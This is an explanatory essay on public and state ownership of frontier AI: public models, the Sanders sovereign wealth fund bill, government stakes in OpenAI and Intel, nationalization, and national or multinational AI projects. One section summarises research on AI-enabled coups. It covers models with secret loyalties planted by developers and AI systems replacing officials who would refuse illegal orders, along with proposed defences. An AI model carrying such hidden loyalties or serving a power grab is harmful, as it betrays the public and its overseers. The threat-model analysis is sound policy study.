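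The Genesis Mission is more ambitious. President Trump ordered it in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data, aiming to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The department starts with laboratories, staff and decades of data that no company has. It also signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its largest planned AI machine, Solstice, is a joint project with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle, so even this programme mixes a public option with outsourcing.

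Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, comes closest to a fully public model. Its developers published the weights, the training data and the methods. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and left out websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to copy them.

India's programme shows the difference in scale between public and commercial AI. In February 2026 Amazon forecast that it would invest about $200 billion that year, some of it in warehouses. At that rate, roughly $550 million a day, Amazon would spend the equivalent of IndiaAI's five-year budget in a little over two days.

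### The critics' case

Staffing may be a bigger obstacle to public AI than money. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, a reply to Sitaraman and Pascal, Lockwood draws on experience of both government supercomputing and the AI industry to argue that staffing is the hardest problem. Sitaraman and Pascal hope to recruit people who would work for less because they believe in the mission, but Lockwood says such people are not available in AI. Besley and Ghatak's model of motivated workers gives some support to that hope, but a company such as Anthropic can offer an engineer both a mission and very valuable shares.

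To match private pay, the government might have to pay some engineers more than it pays the president. Lockwood doubts this would be enough, because ambitious people also dislike slow decisions and colleagues who keep their jobs however badly they perform.

Public funding can also stop suddenly. When Congress fails to pass a budget, a government data centre may sit idle for days or weeks while its chips lose value. In August 2024, Britain's new government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it revived the following year. A company that reversed its plans like this would lose customers, and a research team that had planned its work around the machine would be set back a year.

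Purchasing rules also cause problems. IndiaAI initially allocated work to the lowest bidders. Sitaraman and Parek report concerns that this encouraged companies to supply chips near the end of their useful lives. Officials can easily compare prices, but they need experts to tell them how much useful work a chip will do.

The resulting model will probably be behind the frontier. The developers of Apertus compared it with Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, and commercial models have improved a lot since then. Lockwood considers a separate public effort at the frontier unworkable. He would rather governments worked with companies, as the Energy Department has done for decades, and contributed to the open-source software that most AI developers already use.

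A later event weakened part of his argument. Sitaraman and Pascal had warned that a contractor might withhold an important product because it disagreed with the government, and he asked when a major technology company had ever done so. In February 2026, Anthropic came close to doing this when it refused some military uses. A public model would have made the Pentagon less dependent on Anthropic, but it would also have removed a private company's power to refuse. People who fear government surveillance may regret losing that check.

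### Does a public model have to be the best?

Supporters reply that a model can be useful without leading the field. A town council that wants to translate letters about school places does not need a model that can do research mathematics, and may care more about whether it handles the local language and whether the letters stay on a publicly owned computer. *Public AI* recommends small models for specific public services, which cost far less to train and run.

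Public models are also useful for research. A scientist who wants to know why a model gives biased answers can search Apertus's training data for the cause, whereas with a closed commercial model they can only ask questions and study the replies. But some dangerous abilities appear only in the most capable models, so access to an older public model can't replace access to those.

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (*An Alternative to Regulation*, 2023) add that building AI would teach governments how to regulate it. Officials who have paid for a training run know what it costs and where developers might cut corners. This is plausible, since NASA's engineers used the same kind of knowledge to check their contractors. However, governments can acquire some of this knowledge more cheaply. Britain's AI Security Institute has learned a lot about frontier models by testing the ones companies build.

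Vincent and colleagues accept that a public service has to be good enough for people to choose it. Otherwise it may still train officials and help scientists, but hardly anyone else will notice it.

### What the companies would still do

A public option gives people a choice, but it does not stop anyone from building a more dangerous system. The TVA could offer farmers cheap electricity, but it had no authority over how a private company in Ohio ran its plants. Similarly, a Swiss hospital can use Apertus while OpenAI and Anthropic train their next models under the same commercial pressure as before.

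Competition from a public model could even make a company less careful. In the earlier release example, the company held its product back only because a 3% chance of losing $25 billion in future profits raised its expected costs to $1.05 billion, just above the $1 billion it would earn. If a public model takes some of the company's customers for older products, and the company's future profits fall to $20 billion, its expected costs fall to $0.9 billion and it releases the product.

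A public model good enough to compete with the new product would have the opposite effect. If it cut the expected earnings from the release from $1 billion to $0.8 billion, the company would again hold the product back. But building such a model would take a public developer at the frontier, with staff, chips and money that critics doubt a government can assemble. That developer would also have to decide whether to release its own dangerous models, and ministers might be in as much of a hurry as investors.

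## Would government shares or nationalization change what AI companies do?

A government can become a part-owner of AI companies instead of competing with them. An ordinary share gives its owner a right to income, through dividends or a higher resale price, and a right to control, through a vote on who sits on the board. Companies can separate these rights. Some of Anthropic's commercial partners hold shares without votes, while its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a share that pays nothing but lets it elect directors.

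Giving the government a right to a company's income does not change what the company does. In the release example, the company gained $0.7 billion on average by selling a dangerous product. If the government owned half the shares but had no votes, it would receive $0.35 billion of that gain. The directors would still release the product because that would still be the most profitable choice, and the government would gain a financial reason to allow it. Voting shares would let the government block the release if it wanted to, but the state agency that valued beating a rival at $2.5 billion would have voted for it.

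| Arrangement | Government's right to income | Government's control |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in Intel, 2025 | About 10% of the shares | No board seat |
| Golden share in U.S. Steel, 2025 | None | A veto over some decisions |
| OpenAI's reported offer, 2026 | 5% of the shares | None announced |
| Senator Sanders's bill, 2026 | 50% of the shares | Half the votes, and seats on the board |
| Full nationalization | All of it | Complete |

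### The Sanders bill

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public both rights. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, AI companies would pay a one-time tax in shares to a *sovereign wealth fund*, an investment fund owned by the state. The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. That includes OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as chip and robot makers that have never trained a frontier model.

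Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI work. Google's AI business could no longer share a parent company with YouTube, for example, so it would lose the advertising profits that help pay for its data centres.

The companies would pay with new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 for the government. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own only half the company. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund the same number.

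This last rule would make it expensive to raise money. If a company sold $10 billion of new shares, the fund would own half of the company and therefore half of the new cash, which would cost the existing shareholders $5 billion. The expense might slow the companies down more than the fund's votes would.

A seven-member commission would cast those votes. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Members could not own shares in AI companies. The commission would also choose as many of each company's directors as its votes allowed. At Anthropic, the fund would apparently receive half of the special class of shares now held by the trust, so the trust could no longer elect its directors alone.

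The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so. This protection is much stronger than what directors of a public benefit corporation have. But the bill does not rank the five goals, so a director could defend delaying a release because it protected the public, or going ahead because it kept the company solvent.

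With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. At a company with many small shareholders, most of whom never vote, it would usually win anyway.

The bill also forbids the commission from voting its shares in a way that coordinates rival companies. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this, since all the fund's directors would have the same goals. The ban itself may be the bigger problem for safety. A company that pauses alone can lose its customers to a rival. An owner with votes in every company could make them all pause together, but the ban appears to rule this out.

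### A payment that depends on share prices

Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A yearly payout of 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. If share prices fell by 40%, the payout would fall to $210 billion, or about $610 each. The bill uses the fund's average value over the year, so payments would take some months to reflect the drop.

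Alaska's oil fund has had similar swings for other reasons. It paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

The source of the cash for payouts is also unclear. The fund may not have to sell its shares to make them. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, but admitted that many AI firms make no profit (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*). OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

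Even profitable companies would struggle to pay this much. Every share of the same class receives the same dividend, so the companies would also have to pay $350 billion to their other shareholders, bringing the total to $700 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft already invest nearly all the cash they bring in. Congress would also have to approve the payout each year, because the bill authorises the spending but does not guarantee it.

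The payment could weaken the case for using the votes. If a pause in AI development cut share prices by 10%, it would cost each American about $100 a year. Some people would gladly pay that to avoid a disaster, but they would notice the smaller cheque and might never learn what the pause had prevented. Politicians would then face the same pressure as company directors.

The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. This is a sensible precaution against a soft budget constraint. But Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money, and would face more pressure to do so if every household had a stake.

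In summer 2026, the bill had one sponsor and was before the Senate Finance Committee, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (*American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026). Roll Call described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

### The Intel stake and the offer from OpenAI

President Trump prefers smaller stakes that companies agree to. In August 2025 the government took about 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, without a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, and Trump told *Fortune* that he "should have asked for more", Reuters reported. The deal has been very profitable, but it gave the government little formal say in what Intel makes.

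Sam Altman suggested government stakes in AI companies to the administration for about a year before Trump took up the idea in public. In June 2026 Trump described it as "a partnership with the American public" (Axios' *Trump* (2026)). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at its most recent valuation (The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026)). Altman wanted the other leading American developers to put the same share of their companies into a common fund.

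The public would hardly notice the income, since a 5% annual payout on the $42.6 billion stake is $2.1 billion, or about $6 a person. The offer might matter more to OpenAI, because it came days after the government had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). The stake would give the government a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit OpenAI's releases (Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

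Altman says he wants Americans to share in the gains from AI. That may be true, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that he wants Trump's goodwill or government contracts. The government could also pressure the company into giving it a stake. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, doubt that such a deal can be truly voluntary when the government controls contracts, permits and antitrust cases that matter to the company.

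By the autumn, Trump had not committed to government stakes in AI companies. When TIME (2026) asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He rejected nationalizing the leading developers in the same interview, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Reportedly Wants The Fed To Stop Raising Rates*. He also opposed new regulation, saying, "We're making a lot of money with that industry" (Anews, *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks*, 2026). Given these views, he would probably not use a stake to slow the companies down.

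In July a source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. Any deal might need a new law. The government took its Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, which Congress passed to support American chip factories, and no equivalent law exists for AI developers.

### Control without ownership

A government can change a company's decisions while owning almost no shares. The R Street Institute notes that the Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The share gives the government no right to the company's profits, so keeping the plant open cost the government nothing directly. A government that holds only a veto may therefore care too little about cost, though a right to income carries the opposite risk of caring too much about profit.

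Chinese authorities have used golden shares in internet companies. In 2021 a state-linked firm bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The subsidiary needed the deal to get a licence for news content. China also steers companies through data rules, model registration and access to computing power. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that China therefore has little reason to seize an AI developer, and that doing so might drive away the engineers it needs.

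American soft nationalization has relied more on contracts and emergency powers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows that a new president can undo this kind of control.

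In June 2026 Trump asked developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, but several executives reportedly believed officials expected it. The government then had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its Fable 5 model because it thought users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited. The government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and it owned no shares in either company.

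These interventions were fast, but nobody had settled who had the authority to make them. The Cairo Review describes cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvising a decision about Fable 5. The government gave no public evidence for that decision. A developer has no clear way to appeal such a decision, and the public cannot tell whether officials were cautious or mistaken.

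### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government may also want fewer safeguards than the company does. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks when the two disagreed over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier ruling out lawful uses. After talks failed in February 2026, the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a category meant for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to sabotage.

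Huddleston and DeHaven object that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and chosen another supplier. The label went further because it threatened Anthropic's business with other government contractors. Anthropic sued, and in June the administration denied that it had retaliated unlawfully.

The Pentagon had a reasonable point about democracy, since voters can remove a government whose military policy they dislike but cannot remove Anthropic's directors. But surveillance laws date from before AI could read millions of messages cheaply, so a use can be lawful simply because Congress has not yet considered it. Anthropic's refusal brought the question into public view.

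The Cairo Review predicts that the government will tighten its control in stages, first requiring reports and tests, then requiring permission for some releases, and later bringing the companies into secret military work. A takeover would become likely only after a crisis, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a model that made biological weapons much easier to build. Gradual tightening seems more plausible than a sudden seizure, because the government can get much of what it wants while investors keep paying for the data centres.

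### The case for full nationalization

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the US government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if they fail as businesses. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors, and that if investors gave up, skilled teams and products that millions of people rely on could disappear.

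The proposal would split each company in two. A national laboratory overseen by Congress would develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centres and charge for their use. The laboratory could publish its work, refuse advertising and pursue useful tools instead of artificial general intelligence. It would also have less need to train a huge new model whenever a rival did.

The proposal dates from August, when technology shares were falling. Its condition was further from being met by the end of the year, after Anthropic's November listing valued the company at about $2 trillion. The proposal is therefore best read as a plan for a crash. It is still useful, because a government without one might rescue the companies with public money and leave their owners in control.

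Others would nationalize AI companies for safety reasons, whether or not the companies fail. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) responds to two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who compare AI with nuclear technology. They also worry about the political power of a few firms and argue that the public deserves a share of the returns because it paid for much of the early research. Khanna replies that a government can fence off a reactor but not software that people have already copied. He accepts that the safety argument has some merit for frontier models, but sees no reason to nationalize chip factories or the thousands of small companies that build on those models.

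Khanna also expects government developers to be slower and less inventive. Supporters of a slowdown might welcome this, but it would help only if the dangerous work did not move to a faster developer elsewhere.

### Would the owners have to be paid?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation, usually the market price, when it takes private property for public use. At $2 trillion, Anthropic alone would cost ten times the $200 billion research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages.

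The government may have to compensate the companies even if it calls the transfer of shares a tax. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, whom Huddleston and DeHaven cite, considers Senator Sanders's plan an obvious confiscation. Its supporters can reply that Congress has broad power to tax and that courts rarely treat a tax as a taking of property. But people normally pay taxes in money, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation to raisin growers whom it had required to hand over part of their crop. If a tax were payable only in new shares, the companies would have a serious case for compensation.

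Schneier and Sanders would largely avoid this problem by waiting for a crash, since shares in a failed company are worth very little. The government would still have to deal with creditors and suppliers, and decide which of the companies' huge purchase commitments to keep.

A president would probably also need Congress's approval. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised him to seize them.

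### Would the staff stay?

Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers on civil-service scales and let those who objected leave. This could ruin the plan, because much of what the government would acquire is the researchers' skill, and it cannot force them to stay. OpenAI's board faced this problem in 2023, when most of the company's employees threatened to quit after it fired Sam Altman.

Researchers would be less likely to leave after a crash, when other AI companies might not be hiring. Some would also accept less money to work on a public mission. But Google could survive a crash that ruined a smaller developer, and both Google and foreign companies could still recruit. The government could keep more people by following the model of its national laboratories more closely, where contractors can pay scientists more than civil-service scales allow.

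### Political control and self-regulation

State ownership would give politicians new ways to abuse AI. An administration could train a popular chatbot to avoid criticism of the president, or search users' conversations to identify opponents. The R Street Institute notes that the head of the Federal Communications Commission has already threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also opposes nationalization and warns that it could lead to a Chinese-style system of social control.

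Supporters of public ownership can answer that private owners may also bias their models and have less duty to explain themselves. Senator Sanders's bill would make the commission publish how it voted and protect its members from dismissal without cause. These are useful safeguards, though the Supreme Court has recently weakened similar protections against dismissal for other officials. Neither would replace a company's freedom to refuse an order and sue. Anthropic did both, but a laboratory inside the Pentagon could not have sued the Pentagon.

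A state that owns an AI company must also regulate it. Huddleston and DeHaven worry that regulators would avoid enforcing rules that lower the value of the government's shares, and that officials would buy from companies the government owned. The Atomic Energy Commission's record supports their concern.

A shareholding in one AI company gives the government a reason to favour that company over its competitors. The government already takes 21% of any profits through federal corporate tax, a larger share than the 5% OpenAI has offered, and governments can still restrict what they tax heavily, as they do with cigarettes. But the tax applies to every company, so the Treasury gains about the same whichever firm earns the profit. A common fund with equal stakes in the leading developers would reduce the incentive to favour one of them, though it could still put newer companies at a disadvantage.

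A separate regulator would help more, as it did in Norway's oil industry, provided that it had its own experts and could shut down a public laboratory. American environmental regulators were less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals than private ones, so legal independence alone may not be enough.

Nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic would leave Google, Meta and xAI under private ownership. If a nationalized laboratory paused a dangerous project, it could fall behind them just as a private company would. A single national project could combine all the American developers, but it would still have foreign rivals.

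## Could one state, or several together, run a single frontier AI project?

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MeriTalk, this was the top recommendation of 32 in its annual report, which described AGI as a system at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission wanted Congress to offer AI companies long-term contracts, and it wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies priority over other orders. It did not say whether the companies would have to merge.

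The commission wanted the United States to reach AGI before China. The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers the politics of AI, objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". A country can start a race because it wrongly believes a rival is already racing. For example, the United States built the atomic bomb partly to beat a German project that turned out to be nowhere near success.

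### How much computing power could the government pool?

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what such a programme could train. They assumed that the government would combine the private sector's chips and spend as much as NASA did at its peak. NASA's whole budget was then about 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year today, and Apollo took roughly half of it. Their main calculation multiplies the money by the computing power it buys and the length of the training run:

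0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10^10) × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 calculations

The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware. A dollar initially buys 2.2 × 10^10 calculations a second, and 30% more each year. Training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed. The final factor of 2 accounts for less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed.

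Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales to American customers. They arrived at the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, which would allow a training run of about 3 × 10^29 calculations. They concluded that a national project could reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, about 500 times as many as any model had used by mid-2025 and 10,000 times as many as GPT-4.

The project would need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, which the government could direct to the project under the Defense Production Act. The estimate assumes that the chips run at 40% of capacity and draw proportionally less power. But busy chips often draw nearly full power, and at full power the project could need as much as 18.5 gigawatts.

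By late 2026, Berg and Ho's annual budget looked less exceptional beside private spending. Even the lowest estimate of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are investing in AI within the United States this year, $412 billion, is 1.7 times as large. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Stargate plan alone aims for 10 gigawatts at a cost of $500 billion, though its data centres are in several places.

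The government's main contribution would therefore be to merge what the companies have. Berg and Ho estimate that merging alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. Nobody began the three years of buying, so a project that spent $244 billion in 2027 alone would get only about two-fifths of the computing power in their formula. The rest would have to come from the companies' existing chips, many of which are already used to serve customers.

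Berg and Ho also warn that developers need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply. They estimate what is physically possible, and do not recommend or predict a national project.

### Would one project be safer than several?

Merging the developers could give them more time for safety tests. Suppose three American companies are two months apart, and the best foreign developer is ten months behind the leader. If the leading company stops for a three-month test, an American rival overtakes it. A merged project could test its model for nine months and still be ahead. But the merger might alarm the foreign government into spending more, which would shorten the lead, and the lead could disappear at once if a spy copied the model's weights.

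Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a government could protect a model's weights better than companies do. He uses a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. When he wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third level, which should stop most criminal gangs, and only the top two levels are meant to stop a determined state.

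Reaching those levels would require intrusive background checks, limits on foreign travel and work in windowless rooms without personal phones. Companies have little reason to impose such rules alone, because they would lose staff to their rivals. A single project would remove that problem, though some researchers would leave the field or go abroad. It would also put the most valuable models in one place, where a single theft or act of sabotage could do the most damage.

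Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with lightly regulated private development. They expect a national project to reduce misuse by terrorists and other outsiders, because fewer groups would have the technology. But they rate the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime as high under a national project and medium under private development. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases.

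These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction by default if anyone builds it soon. They want governments to prepare for a worldwide halt to frontier development. Someone who thinks the technical problem is easier than they do might still accept their point that a national project replaces one set of dangers with another.

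Chessen and Martell add that the United States might lose the race that a national project provoked. Training large models takes a lot of electricity, and they report that China adds five times as much generating capacity each year as the United States. China also planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. The United States has better chips, but it needs enough electricity to run them.

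A single project would also leave its staff with no domestic rival to join. Anthropic's founders were able to leave OpenAI and start their own company. In a national project, a researcher who thought the managers were ignoring a danger could resign, but could not try a different approach elsewhere in the country. Secrecy rules might also stop them from explaining why they had left.

### Could a few officials use it to seize power?

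Coup plotters have always needed many others to obey them. The 1991 coup attempt in Moscow collapsed partly because soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace people who might refuse an illegal order with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Developers could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would work for them after the army or civil service adopted it. A small group could have sole access to systems that are exceptionally good at hacking, planning or designing weapons. A secret national project would make sole access much more likely, since the few people in charge would have no competitor with a similar model.

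Davidson and colleagues suggest training models to refuse to help with a coup, having independent auditors search for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. A national project could adopt all of these measures. Congress and the courts, for example, could use their own models to check what the executive was doing. But the people running the project would have to accept these limits before they had the power to refuse them.

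One objection to a single project is that it removes the rivals who might notice or resist an attempt to take over a country using AI. Nobody has yet taken over a country this way, and the argument depends on AI becoming much more capable and reliable. A private company could also attempt such a takeover.

A plan for a single project has already failed partly because people feared that one person would control it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind meant to reach AGI first and use the lead to make it safe. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, Kokotajlo thinks Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI because they did not trust Hassabis with that much power. His account is second-hand, though emails from Musk's lawsuit support it. Anyone who wants a single project has to persuade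 potential rivals to trust its leaders.

### The Baruch Plan

Joint ownership by several states is one way to make a single project easier to trust. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could help make a bomb, from uranium mining onwards. It would license and inspect harmless uses. The American report behind his plan suggested spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would notice immediately and still have plants of their own.

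All countries would be subject to the authority, and none could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Countries would negotiate later how to share the costs. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and insisted on keeping its veto. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out.

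The disagreement over timing is likely to come up again in AI. If American companies share their best models before inspections work, China could take the models and continue its own work in secret. If China stops first, it has to trust the United States to share later. Small steps by both sides would reduce the risk, but only if each could check what the other had done.

### CERN and INTELSAT

Twelve European governments signed CERN's convention in 1953 because accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone. Each member pays roughly in proportion to its national income and has one vote on the governing council, which decides most questions by simple majority. The convention forbids military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

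CERN is a poor guide to controlling a dangerous technology, mainly because it never had to stop anyone from building accelerators. Non-members can build their own, as the United States did, without harming CERN's members, so they have little reason to resent it. Members can also leave easily, as Spain did in 1969 before returning in 1983.

INTELSAT is a closer parallel because it had paying customers and one dominant member. Eleven countries founded the organisation in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Each member's share determined how much it paid towards the satellites and how many votes it had. The United States, represented by the company Comsat, started with 61%. Major decisions needed votes totalling 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so the Americans could block them but could not make them alone.

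INTELSAT's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, linked each member's share to its use of the network. The American share fell as other countries sent more calls and television by satellite. The United States had therefore accepted in advance that it would lose its dominance if the project succeeded, which made INTELSAT attractive to countries that had little influence at the start. INTELSAT eventually had more than 140 members.

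INTELSAT tried to limit competition, with mixed results. Members had to consult INTELSAT before using another international system that might do it serious economic harm. The United States also controlled most of the rockets that could launch communications satellites. It agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German satellite, only if the owners did not use the satellite commercially, which encouraged Europe to develop its own rocket, Ariane. The Soviet Union set up a separate network in 1971. In the 1980s the American government began to support private competitors, and INTELSAT's members privatised it in 2001.

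### A CERN for AI

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" both for a shared research laboratory and for a single developer of the most capable models. Europe started on a shared laboratory on 2 December 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission's support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the states will form a consortium to pool public computing time. The consortium will own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire the researchers and choose the projects.

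The founders expect more than €1 billion in the first phase, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the chip designer AMD. Some of that will be computing time and engineering help instead of cash. The seven states are also considering 100 million hours of chip time a year, enough to keep about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips performed like H100s, a year's allowance could train one model with roughly 3 × 10^26 calculations, somewhat less than the largest model of mid-2025.

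The laboratory will not replace the commercial developers, but it can still do useful work because it plans to study subjects, such as simulating the physical world, where profits are too distant for many investors. Its founders favour open science but have not yet decided on what terms it will publish its models. CERN can publish everything because papers on particle physics do not help anyone carry out attacks, but a jointly owned frontier developer would have to keep its most dangerous models secret.

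### A body with sole rights

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world able to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from training models above a certain size, but companies could still build smaller, specialised systems. The members would share the benefits.

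This would end commercial competition at the frontier more completely than any other design. If the ban worked, the consortium could delay a model for years without losing customers. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not try to show that governments would agree to it. A country that refused to sign could become the only one with a competing project, and the reward for cheating would grow as the members slowed.

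A consortium with sole rights would be just as tempting to a would-be dictator as a national project, but anyone trying to misuse it would have to get past officials from several governments.

### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield proposes a smaller group of the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. He thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable because AI has military uses and the risk of espionage is too high. He ranks his proposal, a private project and a national project on seven criteria, with 1 as the best.

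| Criterion | What it means | Private | National | US-led partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders cannot steal the models | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | It tests AI rigorously before using it | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | It does not cause a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It is unlikely to provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
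| Not prone to misuse | Its owners are unlikely to use AI against people's rights or democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could really happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The partnership ranks first on five criteria but last on feasibility, and the other criteria don't matter if it isn't feasible. The rankings are Belfield's own judgement, and they don't show how large the differences are. He also ranks private companies above a single state on feasibility and on three criteria concerning races, war and misuse. Those three rankings are more surprising, because he is generally sympathetic to government control.

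The partnership would begin with a pilot project that ordered the next generation of chips in advance and trained one model. If this went well, it would build larger computing clusters and bring in the remaining developers. Chip makers would sell their best products to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership, so governments would not have to ban private projects. The partnership could pass its chips on once newer ones arrived, and companies outside it could still build smaller models.

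Belfield would still let companies profit from the models, partly because he thinks they would otherwise resist. The arrangement would remove most commercial competition at the frontier but keep some of the commercial incentive, because a partner that earned money from each new model would still want the next one soon.

Belfield considers several voting systems, including unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by contributions. He expects the United States to reject all of them, because it could be outvoted or the members could deadlock. The United States would probably make the decisions itself and consult its allies. That would give them less formal power than INTELSAT's smaller members had in 1964, when the United States needed some of those members' votes.

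The allies' main protection would be their ability to leave. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC's factories. They could withdraw support from an American project or start their own. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so their threat to leave would not be very convincing.

The high ranking for avoiding a race is also debatable. China could reasonably see a partnership that bought up the best chips as an attempt to keep it behind. Belfield accepts that China might feel threatened, but argues that several governments would find it harder than one to plan a surprise attack in secret, and that the partnership could share some of its safety assessments with China. These points might reassure Chinese officials about an attack, but China would still not have the chips.

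### What Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff

In October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees about three possible outcomes of the AI race, according to The Information, a technology news site. He appeared to prefer an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would audit powerful systems and monitor the use of computing power, but companies would still build the models.

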